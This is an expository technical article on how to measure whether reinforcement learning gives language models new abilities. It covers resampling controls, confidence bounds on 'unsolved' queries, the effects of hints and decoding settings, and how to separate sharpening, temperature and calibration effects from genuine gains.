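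One run per task isn't enough when the target is a fixed set of tasks. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but the evaluator can't tell from those runs whether the others would agree. The paper's design runs each task once and repeats a random 220 of them, for 1,100 runs in total. The number of disagreements between repeats then limits the possible error in the score. At the same cost, the intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

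Evaluators who count all samples as independent make the opposite mistake. Bay and Yearick show that the variance is 1 + (K − 1)ρ times what independence would imply, where K is the number of samples per query and ρ is the correlation between samples of the same query. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ is 1/3, so 100 queries with 16 samples each give about as much precision as 267 independent samples.

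Separating gains from losses requires more samples per query. For queries whose success rate stays at p = 0.5, the false gain is 25 points with one sample per query, 13.7 with four and 7.0 with 16, and adding more queries doesn't reduce it. Finding queries that became solvable at all requires even more samples, mostly on the queries that the base model failed.

The evaluator can also vary the number of samples per query. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes Neyman allocation, which makes the number proportional to the standard deviation of the query's results. The evaluator estimates this from a few samples of each query, then gives more of the remaining samples to queries whose results vary more. This method suits estimating average accuracy on a fixed benchmark. However, *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that,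 after a small first round, it can do worse than sampling every query equally. It is also poor at finding new abilities, because a query with no correct answer in the first round has an estimated standard deviation of zero and gets no more samples.

### A cancelled training run

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed at 500 samples. A test that small can also miss a real improvement. Suppose a team cancelled a long reinforcement learning run because the model had solved 20 of 30 queries before training and only 19 afterwards. In the simplest case, the model failed one query it had previously solved and still failed the other ten.

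If each of those ten queries had probability r of becoming solved, the chance that none did would be (1 − r)¹⁰, which is above 5% for any r up to about 0.26. The result is therefore compatible with training that newly solves a quarter of the failed queries.

The model had previously failed too few queries for the benchmark to reliably detect an improvement. With no losses, it takes six gains to reach p < 0.05 on McNemar's test. If training had given the model a 50% chance of solving each of the ten queries it previously failed, it would have solved six or more only 38% of the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, training would have had to raise the chance of solving each query to about two thirds.

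The team may still have been right to stop. If only a very large gain would have justified continuing, a result of 19 out of 30 is some evidence against a gain that large, but it isn't evidence that the training had no effect. The team could have reduced the sampling error without adding queries by drawing more samples for each one. If the success probabilities were evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the team drew one sample per query, the sampling error in the change in accuracy was about 10.5 percentage points. Sixteen samples per query would have reduced it to 2.6.

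### A complete comparison

The following made-up benchmark has 400 queries with known success probabilities, so the estimates can be compared with the truth.

| Number of queries | Before training (p) | After training (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator draws 16 samples per query from the base model, another 16 from the base model as a control, and 16 from the trained model. A query counts as solved if at least one sample is correct. The counts below are averages from simulating this procedure, rounded to whole queries.

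| First base batch | Solved in second base batch | Not solved in second base batch | Solved after training | Not solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved (226) | 202 | 24 | 189 | 37 |
| Not solved (174) | 24 | 150 | 54 | 120 |

The trained model solves 243 queries, 17 more than the base model solved in its first batch. It gained 54 queries and lost 37. McNemar's test on these counts gives p = 0.09, so the net increase could be due to chance.

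A separate test compares the trained model's gains with those an unchanged model would have made. Of the 174 queries that the first base batch failed, the trained model solved 40 that the second base batch didn't, and the second base batch solved 10 that the trained model didn't. If training had changed nothing, these two counts would be equal on average. A split of 40 to 10 has a p-value of about 0.00002. The excess is 30 queries, with a 95% interval of 17 to 43 under the variance formula that Irankhah and Arif apply to retrievers. The same comparison for losses gives 27 against 14, with p = 0.06.

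Mean accuracy rises 6.2 points, from 26.3% to 32.5%. The 95% interval for this gain is 5.2 to 7.3 points for these 400 queries alone and 3.7 to 8.7 points for queries of this kind in general.

| | Graded gain (%) | Graded loss (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split estimate | 10.34 | 4.12 | 6.22 |
| True value | 11.45 | 5.23 | 6.22 |
| Naive estimate | 12.05 | 5.83 | 6.22 |

Applying the naive estimate to the two base batches would give a gain and a loss of 3.4 points each. Subtracting that gain from 12.05 would give 8.6, well below the true gain.

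The evaluator could then write:

> On 400 queries with 16 samples each, mean accuracy rose by 6.2 points (95% interval 3.7 to 8.7 for queries of this kind). We estimate the graded gain at 10.3 to 12.0 points and the graded loss at 4.1 to 5.8. The trained model solved 54 queries that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. When we resampled the base model, it solved 24 such queries, so the trained model solved 30 more (17 to 43). The trained model failed 37 queries that the base model had solved, compared with 24 when we resampled the base model (p = 0.06). These results are for one training run.

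## When a query can be called unanswerable by a model

To count newly solved queries, researchers first need a list of queries that the base model couldn't solve. They call these queries "unsolved", "unknown" or "outside the boundary", and such words can stand for three different claims:

- The query has no determinate answer. It may leave out information, have several right answers, or come with a wrong reference answer.
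- The model gave no correct answer in n samples.
- The model could not give a correct answer under any reasonable prompt, decoding setting or number of samples.

Evaluators observe only whether the model solved the query in n samples. A faulty query produces the same zero scores as a hard one. For example, if a coding prompt leaves out the function name that the tests call, even a very capable model will fail. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash for planning and scheduling problems, describes how its developers handled this possibility in their training data. When the base model never solved a problem, they had another model and then human reviewers correct it, and they kept it only if the new solution ran and matched the reference result.

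### What zero correct samples rule out

If a query has success probability p, then n independent samples are all wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This stays at 5% or more as long as p is no higher than

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3/n when n is large. This is the 95% upper confidence bound on p after n failures. The last column below shows how likely the model would be to solve a query in 256 further samples if p were at the bound.

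| Samples, all wrong | Highest p at 95% confidence | Pass@256 at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 100% |
| 16 | 17% | 100% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 53% |

Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes 2,995 failures in a row.

The 95% applies to a single query chosen in advance. It doesn't mean that 95% of the queries with no correct samples have a p below the bound. If every query on a benchmark had p = 0.4, about 1.7% of them would fail all eight times, and all of those would have a p above the 31% bound.

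In their paper on diversity collapse, Chen and colleagues calculate that a model with a 99% chance of solving a query in 256 samples will still fail all of the first eight 87% of the time. If each sample has a 5% chance of being correct, the chance of no correct answer is 66% for eight samples, 44% for 16 and 19% for 32.

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* samples the base model eight times on each of 93 hard problems. The model solved 11 of them every time ("Stable"), 32 some of the time ("Partial"), and 50 never ("Unsolved"). For any one of these 50, the model's chance of success on a single sample could be as high as 31% (the 95% upper confidence bound after eight failures).

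After post-training, eight problems moved from Unsolved to Partial and three moved the other way. The report links the eight to requirements "that post-training unlocks". But a split of eight to three has a p-value of 0.23 on McNemar's test, so it could easily be due to chance. The report also has no second batch of samples from the base model. If 24 of the 50 Unsolved problems each had a 5% chance of being solved per sample, the unchanged model would solve about eight of them at least once in another eight samples each. The rise in mean accuracy on the same problems, from 26.9% to 35.9%, is better evidence that the training helped, because it doesn't depend on the Unsolved label.

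The same report has evidence that the base model could solve some of the Unsolved problems. The developers gave it software that let it run its code and revise its answer, along with general written guidance on modelling and checking. Its average accuracy rose to 49.5%. A perfect score on all 43 Stable and Partial problems would give only 46.2%, so the model must have solved some Unsolved problems with its original weights.

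### Sampling the failed queries again

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* gives the most direct measurement of how often such a label fails. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed each of 1,000 maths queries 128 times, but a fresh batch of 128 samples per query solved 19.0% of them. To check that this batch wasn't unusual, Labiad and colleagues drew ten more batches from the same model with the same settings. These batches solved an average of 19.4% of the queries, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between batches. An estimate from all 1,280 samples per query was 19.5%.

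So about one label in five did not hold on the next attempt, although the model and the prompt had not changed. Some of the re-solved queries may be grading errors. The 32B model also graded the answers, comparing each with the reference. If it accepted one wrong answer in a thousand, about 12% of the queries would appear solved in 128 samples. Such errors would weaken the case that the model can solve these queries, but the label would be just as unstable.

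Trained models solve such queries at similar rates. After reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B solved 12.2% of the queries it had previously failed in 256 samples, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 26.4% early in training and 14.3% at the end. The 19.5% figure can't serve as the control for those studies, because the models, queries, temperatures and numbers of samples all differ, but it shows that a rate of 10% or 20% means little without a control.

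Two other models attempted the same 1,000 queries:

| Model | Correct with 1 sample | Solved with 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had failed them all | 0.23% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| A 7B Qwen model after reinforcement learning on similar queries | 16.3% | 24.7% |

With 128 samples, the trained 7B model solved only 5.7 percentage points more of the queries than the 32B model did when it tried them again, but with one sample it was about 70 times as accurate. Labiad and colleagues attribute the 7B model's success to the limited number of samples used to select the queries, but that can't explain a single-sample accuracy of 16.3%. The 7B model was evidently reliable on some queries that the 32B model almost never solved. Part of this may be skill at producing answers that the grader accepts, since the same grader supplied its training reward.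 The table doesn't include the 7B model's accuracy before training, so it doesn't show how much of the 16.3% is due to training.

### How small the success probabilities are

The 32B model's single-sample accuracy of 0.23% is its average p over the 1,000 queries, a tenth of the 2.3% bound for a single query. If every query had this p, 128 samples per query would solve 25.5% of them. The actual figure was lower, so the correct answers must be concentrated on some of the queries.

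The published averages don't determine how the chance of success, p, varies across queries. The table compares these averages with three possible patterns. In the second, 35% of the queries have p = 0.6% and the rest have p = 0. In the third, p follows a beta distribution (α = 0.30, β = 128), so every query has some chance of success, though often a tiny one. The last row is an extrapolation.

| Samples per query | Observed | Same p for all | Two groups | Beta curve |
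|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0.21% | 0.24% |
| 64 | 11.4% | 13.7% | 11.4% | 11.6% |
| 128 | 19.0% | 25.5% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 10,000 (extrapolated) | – | 100% | 35% | 74% |

The two groups and the beta curve both fit well. With two groups, the model can never solve about two thirds of the queries, whereas under the beta curve it would solve about three quarters of them in 10,000 samples and eventually all of them. Telling these apart would take far more than 128 samples per query, and with that many samples, lucky guesses and grading errors could account for many of the successes.

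### Changing the prompt

These figures are all for one prompt. Labiad and colleagues also tested whether hints would help the 32B model with the same 1,000 queries. Each query had up to ten hints, and the 128 samples were split evenly among them, so the model had no extra attempts. The generic hints were the same for every query, such as breaking the problem into smaller subproblems or working backwards from the result. For the specific hints, a model read each query and listed ideas that might help, under instructions not to solve it. The last column gives results for 1,382 queries from another benchmark, Omni-MATH 2, selected in the same way.

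| Source of the hints | 1 sample | 128 samples | Omni-MATH 2, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 0.23% | 19.0% | 11.3% |
| Ten generic hints | 0.32% | 22.6% | 11.2% |
| An untrained 7B model | 0.77% | 28.9% | 15.0% |
| The 32B model itself | 0.82% | 33.8% | 15.3% |
| A 7B model trained to write hints | 2.18% | 39.2% | 18.6% |

The generic hints added 3.6 points on the first set (95% interval 0.8 to 6.3) and nothing on Omni-MATH 2. When the researchers shuffled the trained model's hints so that each query got another query's hints, the model solved 23.9%, about the same as with generic hints. Most of the benefit therefore came from hints that fitted the query.

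The 32B model's own hints best show what it could already do, because they contain no outside help. They raised the share of solved queries by 14.8 points. It is less clear how much of the 39.2% to credit to the 32B model, because the 7B model had been trained on thousands of other queries, with a reward for hints that led the 32B model to a correct answer. A check found the answer in only 0.44% of the 7B model's hints, affecting 3% of the queries.

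Varying the hints also helped. In a separate run with the trained model's hints, using one hint for all 128 samples solved 22.7% of the queries, while spreading the samples over ten hints solved 39.8%. Repeating one prompt many times is therefore a poor way to test whether a model can solve a query at all.

A single greedy answer is weaker evidence still. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 grade-school maths queries from GSM8K that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding and right after reinforcement learning. They then drew 64 samples per query from the base model:

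| Samples per query | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 queries, and its average success probability on them was nearly a quarter. With only eight samples per query, about six of the 29 would have looked unsolved. This is a small set of easy queries, so it doesn't show that the same holds for hard ones.

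Du and colleagues also found that putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500, the examples closed only about a third of the gap between the two models.

### Decoding settings that make an answer impossible

Top-p truncation can reduce p to exactly zero, because the model can produce a given answer only if every token in that answer remains after truncation.

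In the earlier example with three candidate tokens, only token C, with probability 0.04, led to the right answer. Without truncation, 128 samples have a 99.5% chance of including C. With top-p at 0.95, the model would never produce it. With top-p at 0.5, only the most likely token remains, so the step is no longer random.

The bound on p therefore applies only to the sampling settings used in the test. A thousand failures at top-p 0.5 don't bound p for sampling without truncation. Labiad et al. and Chen et al. both used top-p 0.95, so some of the queries with no correct samples may have correct answers that truncation excluded. Truncation can also help a model by removing unlikely tokens that would derail a long solution, so a careful test would include runs with and without it.

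The choice of sampling settings can change a study's conclusion. Earlier work, which used temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.5, had reported that hints beat plain repeated sampling. When Labiad and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH-500 with temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, the advantage disappeared for nearly all of the 25 pairs of models they tried. The hints had probably helped by changing which tokens the top-p cutoff kept.

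### Known and unknown facts

In maths, a model can sometimes work out an answer it has never seen. With a question such as who founded a particular organisation, it mostly has to recall the answer, so repeated failure is stronger evidence that it can't answer.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed a widely used way to sort facts by sampling a model's answers. To test whether fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't know would make it invent answers to other questions, they first had to identify which facts were new to it. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and wrote ten prompts for each question, each with four randomly chosen worked examples of the same kind of question. From each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, which gave 170 answers per question.

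| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Any | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Any | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

If the samples are independent, the 160 failures on an Unknown question give an upper bound of 1.9% on the average success probability. But samples from the same prompt share its worked examples, so they may not be independent. In the extreme case, each prompt either always brings out the fact or never does, and the evaluator has only ten independent observations, one per prompt. Ten failures are compatible with up to 26% of such prompts bringing out the fact.

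Gekhman and colleagues checked the Unknown label by fine-tuning the model on other facts and then testing it. The model answered between 0.4% and 3.2% of the Unknown questions correctly, depending on the training data and duration. This accuracy was higher when they used fewer than ten prompts to assign the labels, so using several prompts improved the labels. The researchers take the low accuracy as a strong sign that the model didn't know most of these facts. However, they measured it with one answer per question, and a model can solve more queries when it is sampled many times. The 32B model's single-sample accuracy on the 1,000 maths queries was even lower, at 0.23%, but it solved 19% of them in 128 samples.

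Two of the paper's examples show how the labels can misrepresent what a model knows. One Unknown question is "Where is Benedict located?", with Hubbard County as the reference answer. The United States has several places called Benedict, so the question has no single answer. The model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The grader also required an exact match, so even "Minnesota", Hubbard County's state, would have counted as wrong. The other question is about Scott McGrew's occupation. The greedy answers included film director and actor, and the sampled answers included musician and journalist. Journalist is correct, so the fact counts as WeaklyKnown, but a model guessing common occupations could have produced the same list.

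*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), which studies a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, simplifies the categories to HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and Unknown. A fact is Unknown if the model never gets it right under several prompts. Whether a fact counts as Unknown therefore depends on how the answers are generated. With greedy answers alone, the WeaklyKnown facts in the 2024 data would also count as Unknown, raising that group from 36% to 53%.

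A model may also hold information that it almost never produces. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares the factual knowledge encoded in a model's parameters with what the model expresses in its outputs. When a model encodes more than it expresses, the paper calls the difference "hidden knowledge". The language models in the study consistently had hidden knowledge, in varying amounts. In extreme cases, a model perfectly knew an answer by the paper's definition but was very unlikely to generate it even once under repeated sampling.

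When none of a model's sampled answers to a prompt is correct, the fact is out of reach under that prompt for someone who needs the model to write it, even if the parameters encode it. The model may still have learned the fact. If fine-tuning later makes the model produce the answer, the training may have added the fact or made existing knowledge usable, and the lack of correct samples beforehand doesn't show which.

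### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can use sampled labels to teach a model to decline questions it would get wrong. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a training set that was half Known and half Unknown facts. They trained one model on the correct answers and another on the same questions with "I don't know" as the answer to every Unknown one. The first model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The second answered 58.7% of them and got 61.8% of those right. As shares of all test questions, the results are:

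| | Trained on the answers | Trained to decline Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Wrong | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| Declined | 0% | 41.3% |

Wrong answers fell by 34.6 points and correct ones by 6.7. Many users would accept that trade, but the 61.8% alone doesn't show the drop in correct answers. The model also declined to answer somewhat more often than expected from the dataset's 36% share of Unknown facts.

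Labeling queries from fewer samples would probably make the model lose more correct answers. With eight samples, a query with p = 0.1 has a 43% chance of being labeled unanswerable, and the developer would then train the model to decline a query that it can sometimes solve. After this training, the model will hardly ever attempt the query, so a later test will again find no correct answers and the label can look right even though it was wrong. If reinforcement learning follows, it will have fewer rare successes to reinforce.

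A good refusal rule doesn't need to establish that the model can't answer. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and refusing does neither, the model should answer only when its probability p of being correct is above 0.5. At p = 0.02, 256 samples would almost certainly include a correct answer, but a user who gets one answer and can't check it is still better off with a refusal. For a coding agent that can run tests and try again, refusing at the same p could be a mistake. The developer should therefore set the threshold according to how much harm errors do, and estimate p for the way people will use the model. Labeling a query unanswerable because the model was never correct in n samples makes the threshold depend on the developer's sampling budget instead.

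### When the label is defensible

Evaluators can make a much stronger claim about a group of similar queries than about one. If m queries with n samples each produce no correct answer, the 95% bound on their average success probability is

1 − 0.05^(1/(mn))

For 50 queries with eight samples each, this limit is 0.75%, compared with 31% for a single query. The formula holds even if the queries differ in difficulty, but it limits only the average p, so one of the 50 could still have a p of 30%.

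The evaluator must choose the group before seeing the results, or draw fresh samples after choosing it. The 50 Unsolved problems in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* don't qualify, because the developers grouped them for having no correct answers. The 1,000 maths queries show how large the error can be. Pooling the original 128,000 failures would give an upper bound of about 0.002% on the average p, but fresh samples gave 0.23%, about a hundred times higher.

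A suitable group could be tasks that one program generates from the same template, such as multiplying two eight-digit numbers. If the base model fails all of them and the trained model solves all of them, that is far stronger evidence of a new ability than a few newly solved queries scattered across a benchmark.

The evaluator also needs to show that each query has an answer and that the grader accepts it. A correct solution from a person or another model is good evidence of both. The prompts should differ in ways that could plausibly matter: with and without worked examples, with hints that the model writes for itself, and with enough room for a full solution. At least some samples should not be truncated.

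Suppose an evaluator takes 100 queries from one such family, uses four prompts with five samples each, and gets no correct answers. The evaluator can report that the model solved none of the queries in 2,000 samples and that its average success probability under these four prompts is below 0.15% at 95% confidence. A fifth prompt might still work. Only evidence other than sampling could rule that out, such as a length limit too short for any correct answer.

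## Separating ability from temperature, calibration and preference

If a trained model gains and loses far more solved queries than the resampling control does, training has changed its success probabilities. The model may still not have learned to solve anything, because changes in temperature, calibration or preference could also explain the result.

Strictly speaking, sharpening makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely, without changing their ranking by probability. Many papers use the word more loosely for any shift of probability towards answers the base model could already produce, including those that were much less likely than its most likely answer.

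Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Confidence can be a number the model states or the probability it assigns to an answer.

Preference is the model's tendency to give one available answer or style over others. For example, training can change which place the model names in response to the earlier question about where Benedict is located, without teaching it about any of those places.

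| Explanation | What it would leave in the per-query data |
|---|---|
| Strict sharpening | Gains where the correct answer was the favourite, losses on most other queries, and the same favourite as before |
| Better or worse calibration | No change, unless the model starts declining to answer |
| Changed preference | Changes on queries where style or interpretation matters, which a different instruction or opening can reverse |
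| New ability | Gains on queries where the base model almost never gave the correct answer, even with other settings and prompts |

### Gains and losses with nothing learned

Take a benchmark of 100 queries. On each, the model gives three possible answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The most likely answer is correct on 50 queries, the second on 30 and the third on 20. Now sharpen the model by squaring the three probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one, or by raising them to the fourth power:

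| Correct answer | Queries | Original | Squared | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 50 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Second | 30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Third | 20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Mean accuracy | 100 | 38.0% | 42.1% | 47.1% |

Squaring produces a graded gain of 7.9 points and a graded loss of 3.8. If a query counts as solved when its success probability is at least 0.6, the model newly solves 50 queries. Using the fourth power lowers the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 samples from 97% to 30% on the last 20 queries, so about 14 of them would count as lost.

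The original model was also perfectly calibrated: answers to which it gave probability 0.5 were correct on half of the queries, and its other probabilities matched in the same way. Squaring raises the probability of its most likely answer to 0.66, but that answer is still correct on only half of the queries. Calibration has therefore got worse, even though accuracy has gone up.

Real temperature acts on tokens instead of whole answers. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two are different. In an example adapted from theirs, a model can write three answers of two tokens each:

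| Answer | Original | Whole answers squared | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| BA | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| BB | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

AB is the most likely answer, but the first token is more likely to be B, with probability 0.56. Sampling at temperature 0.5 raises that probability to 0.62 before the model reaches the second token, so AB becomes less likely. Lowering the temperature can therefore make the model's most likely answer less likely, and a temperature sweep alone doesn't rule out sharpening.

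### Comparing each model at its best temperature

A temperature sweep is still the simplest check. The evaluator samples both models at the same range of temperatures, picks the best temperature for each, and compares the models at those settings on fresh samples to avoid favoring a model whose earlier samples were lucky.

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, trained three small Qwen2.5-Instruct models on competition maths with GRPO. They drew 64 samples per MATH-500 query at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, and repeated this with five random seeds. Before training, a higher temperature lowered the success rate on easy queries and slightly raised it on hard ones. After training, temperature made little difference to the success rate, an effect they call temperature distillation.

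The gains were largest on queries of medium difficulty. On training queries, success rates that started near 40% rose the most, by about 45 points. On test queries, the largest rise was about 35 points, for queries that started near 60%, which majority voting would already have answered correctly. With each model at its best temperature, pass@64 did not increase significantly, and no test query went from unsolved to solved. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and were trained on a public dataset, so larger training runs could turn out differently.

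Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, argue that no single temperature is best for every query. They drew 1,024 samples per query from four Qwen3 models at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. The share of queries with at least one correct answer was on average 7.3 points higher across all these samples than across the 1,024 drawn at temperature 0.6. The full set had about 12 times as many samples, so part of the increase could come from the extra attempts. To check this, they drew 13,312 samples at a single temperature for one model on AIME 2025. The extra samples produced some new correct answers, but GPT-5 reviewed the reasoning and judged them to be guesses.

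On the same 30 queries, the base model solved 27 when sampled at many temperatures, as many as a version trained with reinforcement learning. However, the base model had 128 samples at each temperature, while the trained model ran at only one temperature. A fair comparison would give both models the same temperatures and total number of samples. The paper's example of a query that only one temperature can solve is also weak. The model got 2 of 1,024 samples right at temperature 0.7 and none of 1,024 at 0.9. By the exact test described earlier, chance alone would produce this split a quarter of the time.

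### Matching output entropy

Even at the same temperature, a trained model may spread its probability over fewer tokens than the base model. Yue and colleagues tested whether this explains why their trained models fell behind the base models at large k. They raised the trained model's temperature until its average token entropy matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. On AMC23, a set of competition maths problems, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the entropy from 0.22 to about 0.47.

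The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k, so lower entropy explains some but not all of the narrowing. The test is less informative about the gains at k = 1. It also matches only average entropy, and a model can be nearly certain at the one step that decides the answer and still match another model's average by varying its wording more elsewhere.

Training doesn't always lower entropy. Rath and colleagues found that it did, but they cite a 2026 study in which GRPO raised token entropy in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In such a case, matching the entropy would mean lowering the trained model's temperature.

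### Majority voting and sharpened sampling

Strict sharpening of final answers leaves the favourite answer unchanged. With enough samples, majority voting would then give the same score before and after training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, report the numbers needed for this check. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and drew 16 samples for each of 120 AIME queries:

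| | Single sample | Majority vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| After GRPO | 19.3% | 25.8% |

Voting closes most of the accuracy gap between the base model and a single sample from the trained model. But when voting is used for both models, the gap is still 9.2 points, or 31 queries against 20. Part of this gap could still be sharpening, because sixteen votes may not always identify a model's most probable answer, and sharpening makes that answer easier to identify.

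The check is also less reliable when many different solutions lead to one answer. Suppose three correct solutions have probability 0.2 each and one wrong solution has 0.4. The correct answer wins the vote by 0.6 to 0.4. Squaring each solution's probability and renormalizing gives the wrong answer 0.57, so it wins instead. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that sampling from a sharpened distribution lowered voting accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. Sharpening can lower voting accuracy even while raising the total probability of correct solutions.

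Another approach is to sharpen the base model directly and see how much of the gain appears. Karan and Du's method, power sampling, aims to draw each complete solution with probability proportional to the fourth power of its original probability. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software then picks a random earlier position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps either the old or the new version, with a strong bias towards the one the base model finds more probable. It does this ten times before moving on to the next block. The method needs no training and no grader, but it generates about nine times as many tokens. The results on MATH-500 were:

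| Model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

Power sampling recovered about 86% of the gain from GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone recovered two thirds of it for the first model and just over half for the second. Researchers who compared the trained models using only ordinary sampling would have attributed all of this to training.

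Zhang, Lu and colleagues recovered much less of the gain with power sampling, 18% to 27% for three pairs of models on MATH-500. One reason is that they sampled their base models at temperature 0.6, so the baseline already included some of the benefit of a lower temperature. Measured from temperature 0.25, Karan and Du's figures fall to 61% and 70%, which is still far higher. The models, training and length limits also differed between the studies. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain.

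A low figure may mean that the sampler failed, rather than that sharpening can't explain the gain. On AIME, the share of the 4B model's responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4% under power sampling. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that the published samplers don't reach their target distribution with realistic amounts of compute. In effect, they search for probable text. Drawing 16 samples and keeping the one with the highest average token probability scored 77.0% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 76.9% for *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster version of power sampling.

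Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models to match the sharpened distribution more closely. The instruct model reached 78.4%, but the base model ended up giving very short answers, because shorter texts have higher total probability. Mild sharpening of the instruct model raised pass@k at large k, while strong sharpening lowered it, so a rise in pass@k doesn't rule out sharpening. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) treats a rise in both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school maths as a sign that reinforcement learning expanded the model's distribution, but mild sharpening could produce the same pattern.

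### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also let the base model write the solutions, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed about the most likely token, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on AIME rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training. Lowering the temperature never changes which token is most likely, so it can't explain these disagreements. They could come from sharpening the distribution over whole answers, which made A the more likely first token in the two-token example.

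Every response produced in this way began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which accounts for about 35% of the gain, even though this opening looks like a pure preference, since the base model can write the word and it contains nothing about the query. The 35% figure is uncertain because the base model's accuracy varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

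The later replacements added another 5.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6). When the researchers kept the opening but used the base model's own most likely token at each disagreement, accuracy was only 14.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the trained model's specific tokens rather than from committing to a likely token. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that forced the base model to write that word at fixed kinds of positions cut its accuracy to 4.5%.

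### Planning, execution and verification

Qin and colleagues divide solving a maths problem into three skills: planning (choosing the right steps), execution (carrying them out correctly) and verification (finding and correcting errors). They measured the first two by having GPT-4.1-mini compare each solution with a list of the essential steps and, if no steps were missing, check it for mistakes.

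Even the model with half a billion parameters usually had a valid plan for MATH-500 queries. GRPO mainly improved execution. The trained models made fewer errors in elementary maths and basic logic, but about as many errors in high-school maths facts. On one query, the untrained model's chance of success depended heavily on whether it wrote "unit" or "block", which were mathematically interchangeable. The researchers suggest that training makes the model less sensitive to such accidents. This fits the temperature results. However, the measure of planning could miss a valid approach that isn't in the reference solution.

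They then built an artificial task to find out when reinforcement learning can do more. A small transformer had to work out a hidden sequence of actions from one series of states and apply the same actions to a new starting state. Its pretraining data included a context token that usually revealed the action, but the token was no longer reliable in the later training and test queries. The pretrained model solved about 40% of queries on one try. GRPO again made the model more reliable but raised pass@128 only slightly.

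Removing the misleading hints, reducing the number of possible actions, and using four times as much reinforcement learning data each made pass@128 rise much more. The model became able to solve new queries because they shared actions and rules with queries it could practise on. Qin and colleagues caution that a task with so few possible states is easier to solve by repeated sampling than real mathematics.

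### What post-training does to calibration

A model's stated confidence can change while its probability of solving each task stays the same. If a model used to state 90% confidence in answers that were right 60% of the time and now states 60%, users know better when to trust it, but it solves the same queries. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports that training on the model's own token-level confidence improved calibration without harming accuracy.

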